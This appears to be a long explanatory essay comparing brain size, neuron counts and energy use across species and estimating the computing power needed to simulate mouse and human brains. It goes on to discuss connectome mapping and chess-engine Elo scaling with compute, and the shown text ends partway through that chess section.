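Neurons differ from one another, so energy use may be a better measure than neuron count of the resources a brain needs to run. Biologists generally assumed that the larger neurons in larger brains each used more energy. Herculano-Houzel tested this on six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human) by dividing published measurements of glucose use in awake animals by her own neuron counts. The human brain used 1,264 times as much glucose as the mouse brain, which is close to the ratio of their neuron counts. Glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species and showed no trend with brain size.

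Energy use grows more slowly with brain size than with the number of neurons. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that it rises as brain volume to the power of 0.86, so a brain ten times as large uses about seven times as much energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this to the lower density of neurons in larger brains. Her constant for energy use per neuron is an average. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The average stays steady across species because most mammals have the two kinds of neuron in similar proportions.

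She estimates that a human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts, and a mouse brain about 0.02 watts. People often quote 20 watts for the human brain. Either figure is an upper limit on the minimum power needed for human-level thought, because the brain already runs on that much. A computer may need far more, since a chip may use far more energy than a neuron for the same work. We also can't work out from a brain's wattage how many FLOP/s it performs.

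Mouse and human brains evolved with roughly the same materials and general design, but a human brain takes about 1,200 times as much energy to run. If going from mouse-level to human-level ability takes an AI a million times as much computation, the extra computation must be due to how people build AI rather than to human-level thought itself.

However, a human neuron may do more with its energy than a mouse neuron. *Of mice and men* (2025) compared the same region of the cortex in both species and found that the human cells had many more branches. Neurons that inhibit their neighbours made up 30% of the total in humans and 12% in mice. Simulating every branch could therefore take more than 1,200 times as much computing power for a human brain as for a mouse brain.

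### Plotting ability against neurons

Bowyer thinks the experiments needed to show how computing needs grow with intelligence have already been done in biology. Psychologists have spent decades studying how clever squirrels, crows and ants are, so he proposes plotting the number of neurons in each species, and how densely they connect, against a ranking of the species by smartness. At the linear extreme, a brain ten times as smart would need to be ten times as big; at the exponential extreme, it would need to be about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as big. He guesses the truth is exponential, partly because human intelligence took three billion years to evolve. But the time it took is evidence about how hard brains are to design, not about how much computing it takes to run them, which is what his plot would show.

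The factor of 22,000 also depends on the starting point. If cost grows as eⁿ, going from 1 unit of ability to 10 multiplies the cost by about 8,000, and going from 2 to 20 multiplies it by about 66 million.

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. If ability were proportional to the number of neurons, a gorilla would be a third of the way from a mouse to a human. If ability grew with the logarithm of that number, as on the exponential curve, the gorilla would be about 85% of the way. Ranking the species by ability can't show which is right, because both curves put the gorilla between the mouse and the human. To distinguish the curves, Bowyer's plot needs ability scores with meaningful distances between them.

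The closest thing to such a plot is a 2014 study by MacLean and colleagues of 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to use the end again without first grabbing at the food it could see. In another task, the animal had to stop searching in a place where it had always found food before. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

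Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubts that this reveals much about the evolution of self-control, because the tasks only required animals to hold back a movement, not to give up a small reward for a larger one later. The sample also included 23 primates but only 7 birds. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) notes that the link between brain size and score was statistically significant only among monkeys and apes. Among the other mammals, p was 0.71, so if there were no real link, one at least that strong would still appear by chance 71% of the time.

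Crows fit the curve even less well. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports cylinder-task results for three members of the crow family. Ravens succeeded every time, as did chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large. Jackdaws succeeded 97% of the time and gorillas 94%, though a gorilla's brain is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's. The samples were small, with five ravens and ten birds of each of the other two species, and the test can't distinguish the abilities of two species that both score 100%. Experience may also matter, since these birds had all met transparent surfaces before, whereas four of the bird species in the earlier study improved from trial to trial, as though still learning what the tube was.

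Kabadayi and colleagues found that, among birds alone, larger brains did correlate with higher scores. Crows might also be closer to apes in neuron count than in brain size. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* notes that parrots and songbirds, including crows, have more densely packed neurons than mammals do, especially in the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex.

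Few studies have directly compared ability with neuron counts. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, 2025) know of only one that used measured counts and accounted for closely related species not being independent evidence. In that study, by Sol and colleagues, birds with more neurons more often invented new ways of feeding in the wild. Neuron number relative to body size also predicted this. Caspar and colleagues conclude that neuron counts correlate with ability, but too weakly to infer one species' behaviour from another's.

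### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, but nobody has shown that they are more intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk and process very low-pitched calls.

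Older studies estimated the number of cortical neurons in whales by scaling up from samples of sliced tissue, and reported very high counts, including 37 billion in the pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that these figures are far too high. They found 3.2 billion in the minke whale, where the older method had given 12.8 billion. They counted only half of one brain and doubled the result, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Caspar and colleagues had cited the high whale counts as evidence against using neuron counts to predict ability, but have withdrawn that argument.

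| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 13 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans rank first again if we count only cortical neurons, but someone who wanted that result would choose the same measure. Before they counted the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had proposed that ability increases with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and the elephant has far more of these neurons than we do. There are good reasons to care more about the cortex, but a measure that researchers settle on after seeing the data needs testing on new animals.

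An older measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ), divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score between 7 and 8, and the African elephant scores 1.3. EQ can also misrank animals by ability. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although great apes are more flexible and capable.

### From apes to people

A human brain is three to four times as large as a great ape's. The genetic change behind this may have been modest. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the larger size mainly to changes in the activity of a few regulators, which let the fast growth of the foetal brain continue into early infancy.

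The two species' achievements seem to differ by far more than a factor of four. If their intelligence differs just as much, the last small multiple of the resources needed to run a brain added more ability than all the earlier multiples combined. If those resources grew exponentially with ability, it should have added only about a sixth of the difference in ability between mouse and human. This is evidence against a steep rise in the resources needed just below human level.

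Culture weakens this argument, though. People ten thousand years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing or algebra. Much of what a modern person can do comes from other people's discoveries, passed on through language. Perhaps a slightly better brain was enough to make language possible, and most of the gap opened afterwards without the brain using any more energy.

### Differences among people

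If extra neurons increase ability, people with more of them should tend to do better on tests. Caspar and colleagues describe the human evidence as showing a moderate influence that differs markedly between the sexes. Even a correlation of 0.3 would leave 91% of the variation in scores unexplained. The evidence also relies on brain measurements in place of neuron counts, and brain size may be a poor guide to neuron number within a species. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. Experiments on other animals have had mixed results, with an effect in guppies bred for larger brains and none in laboratory mice.

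*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discusses a puzzle about the speed of AI progress. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI could go from average to genius almost overnight, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

Grace attributes differences in ability between people to mutational load. Each generation adds harmful mutations that natural selection hasn't yet removed, so everyone's brain falls short of the working design by a different amount. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. If she is right, the differences between people are almost useless as evidence of how computing needs grow with ability. Slate Star Codex objects that mutational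 load explains why people differ but not the much larger gap between mice and people.

Perhaps people play chess badly because their brains evolved to do other things. The post compares this to a child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. Good players would be those who can use more of their brain's capacity for chess. This could explain chess and mental arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why people also differ so much at driving, which relies on the sight and coordination that brains evolved for. Another suggestion is that machines stay in the human range for a long time because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. But it would be odd for these strengths and weaknesses to average out at a human level so often.

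The remaining possibility is that people are so far beyond other animals that the human range is wide. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Brain sizes cited in a Slate Star Codex post offer some support. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The post describes this range as about equal to the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, but by its own figures the range is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap is at least 550.

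The largest brain in the sample was less than one and a half times the size of the smallest. If energy use is roughly proportional to brain size, most of the human range of ability must fit within about a twofold range of energy use. The difference between Einstein and an average person therefore probably comes mostly from wiring, health and education rather than from more computation. For an AI, these would correspond to design and training.

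### Brains and artificial networks

Some forecasters compare brains with artificial networks by estimating the training compute of each, counting all the computation a brain does while the animal learns as its training. In one set of estimates, the total is about 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm, 10¹⁷ for a honey bee, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person. The figure for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is 3 × 10²³. Systems with higher totals generally seem more capable, and the forecasters propose that capability is proportional to the total.

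The list can't support that proposal, for the same reason that an ordering of species can't settle Bowyer's question. It shows only that capability rises with training compute, which would also be true if capability rose as the logarithm or the square root of compute. The entries for brains are uncertain by a factor of about ten, and they leave out the learning that evolution did before the animal was born. The comparisons are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 used about 15 times as much training compute as a raven, but ranking their intelligence was a matter of judgment, because there was no task that both could attempt, whether writing an essay or hiding food and finding it again.

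### Different bodies and different tests

Body size affects all of these comparisons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass alone accounts for 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and for about 90% among primates. Male southern elephant seals have brains averaging 1,431 grams and females 899 grams, a difference that presumably reflects body size rather than intelligence. If many of a large animal's neurons serve its body, a plot of ability against total neurons will overstate how many neurons the ability requires. Nobody knows how many neurons to subtract, and the number probably depends on the animal's senses and way of moving as well as its weight.

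Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, identifies two old problems in this research: how to measure brain size, and how to compare abilities between species. Neuron counts have partly solved the first. The second may have no general solution, because species are good at different things. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to call primates uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. Some fish with tiny brains match primates on particular tests. Combining many tests into one score would require deciding how much weight to give tool use, memory for hidden food and the ability to ignore food behind glass. Those weights would affect the shape of the cost curve, as any choice of scale does.

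## Simulating mouse and human brains: the computing each needs

Neuroscientists can estimate a brain's computation by writing equations for how its neurons behave and counting the operations a computer needs to solve them. This is more direct than counting neurons or measuring energy use. Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but estimates of the computing a realistic model would need still range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

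### Counting the operations

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together in time, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) to the neurons it connects to. A simulator must track the state of every neuron and compute what each spike does at every synapse it reaches.

The computing power that synapses need is the number of neurons times the synapses per neuron, the spikes per second and the FLOP each synapse uses per spike. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses and fires four times a second, a common assumption for rodent cortex, and each synapse uses 10 FLOP per spike, the total is 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A human brain with 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and the same firing rate and FLOP per spike would need 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These inputs are rough. The 10 FLOP is a round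 number, and estimates of the synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Many simulators instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. A synapse that carries four spikes a second then gets 10,000 updates a second, so the synapses need 2,500 times as much computing power. Event-driven simulators compute only when a spike arrives, but most software doesn't yet support them well, and they save less when many neurons fire at once.

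The computation needed to simulate the neurons themselves depends on the model. The simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats a neuron as a single point that gathers charge, slowly leaks it, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model also simulates the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP. Dividing the neuron into five compartments, so that its branches can behave differently from its body, multiplies that by about five.

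*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes from 0.3 million FLOP/s, if it is modeled as a single point, to 4 million, if it is modeled as five compartments. It also takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The table uses these figures for both species, assuming that a human neuron needs as much computing and memory as a mouse neuron. The two synapse rows use the round numbers above.

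| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses alone, updated when spikes arrive | 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Whole brain, simple neurons | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Whole brain, five-compartment neurons | 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Synapses alone, updated every 0.1 ms | 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

Max Schons, one of the report's two lead authors, later gave much higher numbers. *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the mouse at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), compared with about 0.1 petaFLOP/s in the 2025 report, and the human at about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s). The later figures are close to the table's figures for updating every synapse at every step, so the two works probably differ mainly in how they treat synapses. Their memory estimates agree.

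In every row, simulating a human brain takes between 1,200 and 1,400 times as much computing power as simulating a mouse brain. The calculation starts from neuron counts, so it isn't independent evidence for the ratio of 1,200 that those counts give. It shows only that, with the same modelling method, the computation grows in proportion to brain size. The choice of method can matter more than the species. Updating a mouse's synapses every 0.1 milliseconds takes more computing power than updating a human's only when spikes arrive.

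More detailed models could need far more computing. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on how much of the biology the computer has to reproduce. This uncertainty, a factor of 10¹⁵, is much larger than the difference between mouse and human, a factor of about 10³.

### Matching the brain without copying it

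A computer might be able to do everything a brain does without simulating its neurons, just as a pocket calculator adds numbers with far less computation than simulating an accountant would take. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used four methods to estimate this lower computing requirement in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

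The mechanistic method multiplies as shown above, with only as much detail as the brain's tasks seem to need. Carlsmith assumed that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second and that each takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina or the areas that recognise objects, and scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain.

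The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The communication method compares how much information moves around a brain with how much moves around a computer. Carlsmith thought this method worth pursuing but didn't base his conclusion on it.

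He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The lower figure is roughly the peak speed of a single H100, a widely used AI chip. But having the right software is a big assumption, because possibly nobody knows how to write it.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers gave a much higher estimate, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, in his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He counts the processing inside each neuron, whose branches filter and combine signals before they reach the cell body. He compares one neuron to a whole convolutional network, a type of artificial network used to recognise images. On that view, models that treat neurons as simple points leave out most of the brain's computation.

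His figure is close to the physical limit. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain could erase at most seven bits per operation, and digital arithmetic normally erases far more. Human-level thought is therefore unlikely to need so much arithmetic. Copying the brain's mechanism could still take that much, because a digital computer may need many operations to calculate the effect of a few molecules moving.

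### The largest simulations

Several groups have run models at or near the size of a human brain. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues reported simulating a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer. The model had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China went on to simulate the whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They used 14,012 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models. They took the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres across from one type of brain scan, and the probability that one cube connects to another from a different type. The model ran 120 times slower than real time, so about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to communication between GPUs, which spent much of their time waiting for spikes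 from one another.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an even larger run. Its model also has 86 billion neurons, but it has 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers joined by a fast network) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The computation took about 48 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for messages. The paper doesn't state how much brain time the run covered, so we can't work out the slowdown.

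The model sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, only about 1% of those nodes' peak. Most of the work is looking up scattered synapses in memory and passing tiny messages between nodes, with little arithmetic. The average message was 357 bytes, while the network works best with several thousand bytes at a time. Feng and colleagues bundle messages together and use the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send some early.

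The program also saves memory by not storing most of the synapses. It generates each neuron's connections at random from a starting number, and can use that number to generate the same connections again whenever the neuron fires. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But the method works only because the connections are random and never change. A simulation of a real brain would have to store the brain's wiring in memory and update it as the brain learned.

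*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) projects that the team's software could handle the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer in Germany, while storing every synapse. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. It had about three times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but they were simple neurons with random connections.

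| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of K |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |
| Random network | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs |
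| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku |

The models in the last two rows have about the same number of synapses but used very different amounts of hardware. The macaque model, also run by Golosio and colleagues, uses point neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time. The mouse model, which Kuriyama and colleagues presented in November 2025, uses biophysical neurons, whose equations follow the physics of the cell. It ran on more than 4,000 times as many Fugaku nodes as the macaque model used GPUs, though each of those GPUs is only a few times faster than a node.

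Kuriyama and colleagues estimated that their mouse cortex simulation ran at 7.31 petaFLOP/s. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, about 1,800 times as many as their model. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating it would take 13 exaFLOP/s and about 260 million nodes.

This estimate assumes that a human neuron needs no more computation and has no more synapses than a mouse neuron. The mouse model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, whereas one count of 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex works out to about 10,000 per neuron. Scaling by synapses instead would give 46 exaFLOP/s. The estimate also assumes that communication doesn't slow the larger machine, and it leaves out the cerebellum, where most human neurons are. It also assumes that the human model runs at the same speed as the mouse model. If the mouse model ran ten times slower than real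 time, simulating a human brain in real time would take ten times as much computing power.

The LineShine runs provide some evidence that the computation needed to simulate a brain of simple neurons grows almost in proportion to its size, at least from about ten mouse brains up to one human brain. Feng and colleagues started with 144 nodes simulating about 670 million neurons, less than 1% of the human brain, and increased both numbers by a factor of 128. The computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. If the work had grown faster than the number of neurons, the larger runs would have taken much longer. Efficiency fell only to 91%, or 77% with start-up and shutdown included.

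### Why none of these is an emulation

An emulation has to behave as a particular brain would, whereas a simulation can have the right number of neurons without behaving like a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that an emulation's behavior must have the same internal causes as the brain's, so that it is also correct in untested situations.

None of the large models has the right wiring. The cubes in Lu and colleagues' model each hold about two million neurons on average, and the scans don't show which neuron in one cube connects to which in another, so Lu and colleagues assigned those connections at random. The model has about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

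Researchers also don't know how strong each synapse is, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. They can adjust these values until the model's activity resembles recordings, but many different settings can produce similar activity. Lu and colleagues tuned their model against brain scans, and the correlation between some simulated signals and the measured ones was then above 0.98. Such scans track blood flow over large groups of neurons, so a close match is only weak evidence that the model's individual neurons behave correctly.

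Predicting brain activity is useful for studying vision, but it isn't enough for emulation, because an artificial network can do it without copying any of the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It then predicted how the neurons would respond to new films.

The simulations also leave out processes that may be essential. CerebroSim's synapses never change, so the model can't learn or form memories. Few models include neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. Adding such processes could require more computation, and nobody knows which ones an emulation needs.

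The Blue Brain Project tried to include more biology. Its researchers modelled 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex, with realistic shapes and ion channels, and 14.2 billion synapses. They had no complete wiring diagram, so they connected neurons whose branches came close enough together, then removed connections until the density matched experiments. Yves Frégnac, a critic of the project, argued that this produces a brain realistic only in its statistics, which matters because two circuits with the same statistics can compute different things.

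### Mapping a mouse brain

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, and this proofreading has usually been the most expensive step.

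The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons, which can take 40 hours for one neuron. Current projects aim for pieces of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

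A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain could take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 to $300 million and proofreading $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

He bases this on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its smallest parts. Protein barcodes mark each neuron with its own combination of colours, making it easier to trace. Google's AI system PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

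The higher of his two estimates looks easier to defend. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83 to $250 million, and adding imaging brings the total to about $280 to $550 million. Reaching $100 million would require cheaper imaging too. The 84-fold gain also comes from a preprint that used high-quality images, so it may not hold for a whole brain.

For a human brain, Schons simply multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome. Storing the images without compression would take more than two zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025, by one estimate.

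A mouse connectome still wouldn't show how the neurons behave. Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that make one synapse stronger than another. Synapse size helps, since Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that it reliably predicts strength in one area of mouse cortex. But researchers would need similar rules for many kinds of neuron, and would need to check them against recordings from living brains.

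### Worms, flies and fish

Computing power isn't the obstacle to emulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm connected to a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviours, but nobody has a full emulation.

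Most of the missing information is about neural activity. The most any experiment has recorded at once is about half of the worm's neurons, in worms that couldn't move. In freely crawling worms, the share drops below a third because the head swings too fast and the body bends too much for the software to track the neurons. One analysis found that a model would need almost ten times as much recorded data as existed in 2024 to predict the worm's neural activity well.

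The fruit fly has 140,000 neurons, and researchers completed the connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024. A group at Berkeley used it to build a model of the whole brain from simple simulated neurons. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, the activity that spread through the wiring roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced activity involved in grooming. This suggests that the wiring alone contains much of the information about what a circuit does. But most of the model's neurons stayed silent, and it couldn't fly, court or learn.

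A fly-sized simulation runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Better fly models mainly need activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal, and more information about the molecules at each synapse. In the closest project to this, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. They released the recordings in 2025 and expected to complete the connectome in 2026. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later datasets should be cheaper.

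Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, if the field gets enough money. He guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer than that, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

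### What limits each size of brain

Missing data is clearly what limits simulations of worm and fly brains. With more computing power, researchers could try more settings for their models, but they still wouldn't know which setting is right.

The hardware needed to simulate a mouse brain depends partly on the neuron model. With simple neurons, processing and memory are manageable. A single recent GPU can do 0.1 petaFLOP/s but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the 1 to 2 terabytes needed would take four to seven GPUs. Schons suggests about 20 in practice. With biophysical neurons, simulating the cortex alone used most of one of the world's largest supercomputers, so processing and communication still matter.

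Even so, data is the bigger problem for a mouse emulation. The best microscopes can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record them all. Researchers will therefore have to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, probably by studying smaller animals in which they can measure all three.

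For a human brain, hardware is also a limit. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform 1.74 exaFLOP/s. On paper, that is enough for the table's estimates with simple or five-compartment neurons, but not for updating every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. Moving data fast enough is harder than providing that memory and speed. The runs by Lu and colleagues and on LineShine both suggest that processors spend most of their time waiting for memory or messages, so faster processors would help little.

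This bottleneck is getting worse because memory and the connections between chips improve more slowly than processors. Every two years, peak processing speed has grown about 3 times, memory speed 1.6 times, and connection speed 1.4 times. If simulating a human brain takes 1,200 times more of each than simulating a mouse brain, then at these rates processors will take 13 years to improve that much, memory 30 years, and connections 42 years. Buying more machines can shorten the wait, as can event-driven software or chips designed for spikes. Intel's Hala Point, a system built from such chips, can already hold 1.15 billion simple neurons.

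But no one could yet use such a machine to emulate a human. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Electrodes record at most a few hundred neurons at a time in living people.

Missing data also makes it hard to estimate how much hardware an emulation will need, because researchers don't know how much detail it needs to include. If a few compartments per neuron are enough, a large computing cluster already has the processing power for a human brain. If an emulation had to follow individual molecules, processing power would be the limit even for a worm, since simulations at that level rarely cover more than a few millionths of a second and can't yet handle a single neuron.

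## Board games: playing strength against computation

Researchers can vary the computing power given to a game-playing program, keep everything else fixed, and measure the change in playing strength on an agreed scale, the Elo rating. They can do this in an afternoon, whereas nobody can yet give an emulated brain more computing power and measure how much cleverer it gets.

### The Elo scale

If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's odds of winning are 10^(D/400) to 1. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64%. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 64% over a hundred games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

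Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the way the computation required grows with ability depends on whether ability means the rating or the odds of winning. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 50 Elo points. Ten doublings then add 500 points and take about a thousand times as much computation, so the rating grows logarithmically with computation, and the computation required grows exponentially with the rating. Each doubling also multiplies the odds of winning by 10 to the power 50/400, or about 1.33. Since 2 to the power 0.415 is also about 1.33, the odds grow as computation to the power 0.415, and the computation required is a power law in the odds. Both descriptions apply to the same games, and in both, ten doublings give the stronger player odds of about 18 to 1 against the original.

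Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The ratings are also relative, and the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

### Chess programs with more time

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead through possible moves and replies and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give a simple example of why looking further ahead takes much more computation. If every position allows ten moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Real engines skip most of these positions. Starting from the opening position, Stockfish 17 searched only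 about ten times as many positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 as to reach 20.

The simplest experiment is to play an engine against a copy of itself that has twice as much time. This measures the effect of computation used during play, because the program stays the same. The computer-chess site rebel13.nl reported 35,750 games with 11 engines in *time odds matches* (2021). The table gives the Elo gained from each doubling for four of these engines.

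| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Clover 2.4 (3200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

The gain is smaller for stronger engines, and for most of them it shrinks as they get more time. The rise from 15 to 24 for Stockfish 14 is probably noise, because those two matches had only a few hundred games each.

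The gains from deeper search shrink for more than one reason. Guid and Bratko tested three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns depend partly on how well the engine evaluates positions. An engine that already judges positions well may have fewer mistakes left for a deeper search to correct.

The other reason is that draws pull the score towards 50%, which makes the Elo difference look small even when the faster player almost never loses. In the slowest matches, Stockfish 14 drew 89% of its games and Fruit drew 44%. Openings that favour one side produce fewer draws and can make the measured difference much larger. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own tests, compares version 17 with version 14 when each has a minute a game plus a little extra for each move. Version 17 was 72 Elo points stronger from balanced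 openings and 164 points stronger from openings that favour one side.

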